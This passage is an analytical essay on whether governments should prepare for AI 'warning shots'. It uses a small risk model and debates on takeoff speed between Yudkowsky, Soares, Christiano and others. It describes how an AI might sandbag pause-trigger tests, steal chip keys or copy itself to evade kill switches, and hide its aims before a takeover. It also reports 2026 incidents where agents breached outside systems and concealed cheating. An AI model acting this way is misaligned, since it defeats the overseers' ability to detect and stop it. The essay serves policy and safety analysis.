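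It is hard to find anyone who accepts all four steps of the objection. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close. It calls preparing for warnings "basically pointless" if the early picture of AI risk, which it associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is right, but then argues that the case for that picture has weakened. *MIRI Conversations*, a summary of a debate about takeoff speeds, concludes more mildly that people should concentrate on technical research if takeoff will be abrupt, and on governance and institutions if it will be gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. Leicht thinks such a treaty is infeasible but still recommends preparing. The objection therefore combines claims from different people, most of whom would reject it as a whole, but it still needs an answer because each claim is plausible.

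### A simple model of the risk

Let *q* be the chance that somebody carries out a dangerous training run, *w* the chance that people then get a usable warning, and *r* the chance that their response works once they have it. If a dangerous run ends in catastrophe unless people get a warning and respond successfully, then

risk = *q*(1 − *wr*)

These numbers are only illustrative. With *q* = 0.30, *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the risk is 0.27. Suppose better incident reports raise *w* to 0.6, and playbooks and prior authorisations raise *r* to 0.4. The risk then falls by about four percentage points, to 0.228. But if the takeover is sudden, *w* is 0 and the risk is 0.30 whatever *r* is, so only lowering *q* helps. Halving *q* would reduce the risk to 0.15.

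The model leaves out the chance that a dangerous run happens to produce a harmless system. Including it would reduce all these figures by the same proportion, so the comparison would not change. MIRI's research leaders would reduce them only slightly, since they put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Nobody can be certain that *w* is 0, though. Someone might be 90% sure that a takeover would be sudden, and think there is an 80% chance of a usable warning if it isn't. Then *w* is 0.08, and with *r* at 0.4, preparing a response lowers the risk by about one percentage point, to about 0.29. In expectation, that is about 80 million of the eight billion people alive, which is not negligible. But multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can justify almost any project, so a fairer test is whether the same effort would achieve more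 if it went into prevention.

The three quantities also affect one another. A government with an impressive playbook may feel safe enough to allow runs it would otherwise have stopped. Even with the better values of *w* and *r*, a rise in *q* from 0.30 to about 0.355 would be enough to return the risk to 0.27 and cancel the playbook's benefit. But governments may also limit stronger systems after an early accident with a weak one, which would lower *q*.

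### Takeovers lasting hours, weeks and a year

An AI takeover may be sudden for a treaty body but not for a duty officer. We could measure how sudden it is by the time between the first sign that people could recognise as an AI seizing power and the point when they can no longer prevent it.

| | Hours | Weeks | A year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | Full value, because it works before the clock starts | Full value | Full value, with time to stop further runs as well |
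| Playbooks | Only steps that machines carry out automatically | A research freeze within a day, then shutdowns at named sites | Time to sign treaties drafted beforehand |
| Prior authorisation | Very little, since waiting four hours for a reply could be too long | Most useful, since governments could act but not negotiate | Some use, though there would be time to ask permission |
| Shared situational awareness | Only through limits that governments adopted earlier | Incident reports and live monitoring | Inspections and scientific assessments too |

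Prior authorisation is unusual because it matters most in the middle column. Governments with a year could get permission in the ordinary way, and governments with a few hours probably couldn't use permission they already had.

A playbook can do better in the first column if it is triggered before any attack. The trigger would have to be a stage of AI development, such as agents training a better model without human direction, so that nobody has to catch a system misbehaving. MacAskill's one-month pause could work this way if governments agreed on it beforehand and it started automatically at that stage. In the model, such a pause lowers *q* because it comes before anyone has built a system able to take over.

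An AI that wanted to avoid the pause might deliberately do badly on the tests that trigger it. Faking the readings of a power meter it can't reach would be harder, but electricity use and computing operations are only a rough guide to ability. The best trigger would therefore use both kinds of measurement.

Another automatic measure is a chip that stops working unless inspectors renew its permission every day. The chips would stop if the inspectors did nothing, so nobody would have to notice an attack. Daily renewal might well be enough to contain a system somewhat more capable than those of 2026. But a superintelligence could first steal the digital keys or copy itself to older hardware. MIRI expects it to try many approaches at once, and only one would have to succeed. Ordinary faults would also sometimes stop hospitals' and banks' AI services, so governments would be tempted to make the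 renewals less frequent.

In the bottom row, awareness can help even if the takeover itself gives no warning. When Bengio addressed the Security Council in September 2026, he used that summer's incidents to argue for licensing frontier AI, Stanciuc reported. He also rejected the companies' complaint that competition gives them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." If licensing followed and lowered *q* from 0.30 to 0.25, the risk would fall by five percentage points even with *w* at 0. That is slightly more than the reduction from better warnings and responses in the favourable case.

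### Would warnings come first?

An AI system can lose its chance to seize power by waiting. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers retrain and replace their models frequently. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of seizing power now and would have a 90% chance in two years, but only a 5% chance of lasting that long with its goals unchanged. Waiting gives it a 4.5% chance of success, so it does better to try at once. The attempt would fail nine times out of ten, and people could then investigate it. The post adds that a system that expected to pass its goals on to its successors could wait for one of them to act.

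Abilities are also uneven. A model may be very good at breaking into computers but poor at judging what else a takeover requires, so it might mistakenly act too early. A developer may also run thousands of copies. If each of 1,200 copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving itself away, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because identical copies tend to make or avoid the same mistakes.

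In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could get better at hiding its actions without making a series of increasingly successful takeover attempts. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would wait until it could hide everything before striking. Its ability to hide might improve smoothly, perhaps over a few hours, while observers saw no attempts and then a complete takeover. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the AI knows how well it can hide, which it can't safely test on people it has never tried to deceive.

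The incidents of 2026 count against the claim that AI systems misbehave only when they can get away with it. The largest involved Hugging Face, but Stanciuc reported that OpenAI has confirmed its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Bengio told the Council that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. The agents hid their actions badly and left investigators a lot of written evidence.

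However, these agents were trying to find out about a test, and there is no sign that they were planning to take power. Their behavior is weak evidence of how a system would act if it understood that a single failure would end its chances. They may also have been discovered because they were clumsy. Known incidents are a poor guide to how well AI systems can conceal their actions, since the systems that do it best are the least likely to be caught.

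Yudkowsky and Soares gave this reply before the incidents. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", so any visible disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. Another part, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, adds that an AI that knows it is being tested might stop the worrying behaviour wherever its overseers can see it. MIRI warns that training can also hide problems, because developers who reject models with dangerous-looking thoughts may only drive such thoughts "underground". If 2027 brings fewer incidents than 2026, outsiders will have trouble telling whether AI systems have become safer or just better at hiding dangerous behaviour.

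The reply is probably right about a finished superintelligence. In the model, the 2026 incidents are a reason to think that present training methods produce systems that break rules, but they give little reason to raise *w* for a system far more capable than the ones involved. But weaker systems will do much of the research that leads to a superintelligence. If people caught one of those systems sabotaging safety work, they would have a warning about its successor before the successor existed. How much they could do with that warning would depend on how much time separated the two systems.

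### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that this period would last years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent times. Even this slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history, and it might take only a few years.

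The argument is that many companies are competing to make AI as useful as possible, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will put it to work. By the time an AI could take over, weaker ones would already have transformed the economy. Christiano expected the danger to become obvious well before that point, leaving some time for researchers to test safety methods and for policymakers to respond.

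Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain. It is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet humans have reached the moon and chimpanzees have developed nothing close to that technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. Engineers do try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this explained only why the one known case might not apply to AI, and that it gave no positive reason to expect smooth progress.

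Nuclear reactions show how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect, an example Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to 0.99 new ones, a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out after a thousand generations. At 1.01, the thousand become about 21 million. AI research could cross a similar line once each improvement enabled slightly more than one further improvement of the same size. Nobody knows where that line is, or whether chip shortages would keep AI research below it.

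Yudkowsky also doubted that the economy would provide the warning, because regulations and habits delay the use of new technology and output could stay on its usual path until the takeover. Events up to late 2026 fit parts of both accounts. As Christiano expected, weaker systems were already doing a good deal of the work at AI companies, and people outside could see it. But world output was growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years. A government that waited for Christiano's four-year doubling before acting could miss a takeoff that began inside a laboratory.

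Later estimates are consistent with both views. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of AI research and development to being able to do all of it. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than a year, 30% less than three years and 70% less than ten. The same change for cognitive work across the whole economy could be quicker, with a 10% chance of taking less than three months, though he called that number especially shaky. His estimates only cover the period until AI can do all the work, and progress could be faster after that.

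If Davidson is about right, governments will probably have more than a year in which AI visibly does a growing share of the research. That period may have begun by August 2026, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development. Anthropic's measure differs from Davidson's, though, because people still worked alongside Claude.

Christiano was not certain either, and put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own measure, at about one in three. A gradual takeoff could also still end in a sudden takeover, since a system could hide its aims throughout a three-year takeoff and then act in an afternoon. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument needs only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, at whatever speed.

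Slow institutions could still make good use of those three years. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects that, unless there is a rapid intelligence explosion, governments will become much more receptive to drastic measures after AI begins to disrupt economies and politics but before superintelligence arrives. Limits adopted in that period would lower *q*, so they would help even if a takeover would have come without warning.

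### Whether anyone would act on a warning

In July 2022, passengers on the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*, heard a loud bang on the way up. Sensors on the carbon-fibre hull recorded a permanent change in strain. The operator, OceanGate, had presented those sensors as a safety measure, but nobody there recognised the readings as an emergency. The *Titan* made several more dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to argue that measurements don't help people who don't know which ones mean danger. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in June 2026, when they traced an alarm to the agents' message board and let the test continue.

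NASA learned from the fire that killed the three crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and redesign the cabin, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could learn from an accident in this way, because developers train their systems without understanding how they work inside. The Hugging Face investigations partly support this view. METR and OpenAI reconstructed what the agents did and found written evidence of why, but that isn't enough to know which part of the training to change.

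People may not agree that they have had a warning. After an early Microsoft chatbot alarmed its users in 2023, the essayist Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted by a reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). If an incident causes nothing terrible, somebody can always call it a minor bug. People disagreed in this way over the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, which one side attributed to misalignment and the other to corporate negligence.

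*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a highly capable model undermining security might settle such arguments, provided that its actions made sense only if it was misaligned and trying to escape. The 2026 agents met much of this standard, but they were pursuing a test scorer, which left other explanations open. The post acknowledges that clearer evidence might come too late.

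Governments can also accept a warning and do little. Soares argued this in 2022 in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, citing research that makes viruses more dangerous as an example. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its source. Few laboratories do the riskiest work, so a ban would have disrupted fairly little research. Yet in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares found that such research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States was moving to stop funding it.

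This is discouraging, but the uncertainty about the virus's origin makes it a hard case. After Chernobyl, where nobody doubted the cause for long, governments adopted two conventions in five months. By late 2026, the response to AI incidents was somewhere between these two. That year the Security Council met about loss of control, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel. This was more than the "collective shrug" with which Yudkowsky and Soares said people had met earlier warning signs. But no government had limited training because of what happened at Hugging Face.

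A warning can also produce the wrong policy. If terrorists used AI to make a deadly virus, companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that governments should let them hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* assesses several possible disasters, including AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on infrastructure, on criteria including how likely they are and whether they would come early enough. It concludes that, quite plausibly, no warning will produce an adequate response, and advises policymakers not to wait for a warning.

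But the same evidence favours preparing, because a shock tends to help whoever already has a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares note that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if people in several governments were ready. Chatham House starts from a very different place but reaches much the same view, arguing that crises often produce some kind of governance and that its quality depends on prior preparation.

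### The missing premise

A sudden takeover defeats only the preparations that depend on a warning, such as playbooks for responding to an attack and permissions to stop one. Prevention then matters more, because it is the only defense left. This is why the leading proponents of the sudden-takeover view ask governments for more institutions. MIRI calls a "wait and see" approach probably not survivable, and its draft treaty would ban large training runs long before anyone could identify a hostile system.

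The objection's conclusion of "almost nothing" follows from a sudden takeover only if prevention is also infeasible. Leicht comes closest to making this case, arguing that governments have neither the incentives nor the shared understanding to agree beforehand. But an unlikely agreement may still be worth pursuing, and the model gives a rough estimate of how unlikely it would have to be before it wasn't.

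Suppose a government can make only one of two efforts. One is to prepare responses, which would lower the risk from 0.27 to 0.228 if the takeover is not sudden and have no effect if it is. The other is to campaign for limits that would halve *q* if other governments accepted them. If the campaign has a 20% chance of success, it is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of a sudden takeover above about one in three. If it has only a 5% chance of success, that threshold rises to about 82%. If a sudden takeover is certain, the campaign is better as long as it has any chance of success.

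These figures assume that the two efforts require the same resources and that limits would halve *q*. A treaty that bound only careful developers might not lower *q* at all. But national licensing and conditions on chip sales could each lower it slightly without the agreement that Leicht thinks impossible.

MIRI responds to the point about political will by saying that it is often true "right up until it suddenly isn't". It says a change could come from an alarming crisis or near miss, a wave of public support, or better understanding among policymakers. A crisis or near miss seems to conflict with the view that there will be no useful warnings, but the two are consistent if the crisis comes from a weaker system.

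MIRI also describes a path with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for things like attacking critical infrastructure, and each would track its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to verify them. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles a small part of this. Governments moving at that pace could easily be too late if a takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028. Yudkowsky and Soares do not recommend small steps that leave a shutdown for later, because they are not confident that the danger will become much clearer in time.

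MIRI's most urgent request is for an "off switch", the ability to shut down frontier AI projects or impose a general ban. Governments would identify the companies involved, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and decide who gives the order. This preparation could matter even if a takeover is sudden, but the order would have to come before a superintelligence exists. MIRI hopes the off switch will find wider support than a ban because it would also help with smaller accidents, such as AI agents stuck in loops that slow the internet. It would also be useful in a takeover lasting weeks, since officials would already know which sites to contact. But the longer governments wait, the more businesses and public services will depend on AI, and the harder it will be to use the switch.
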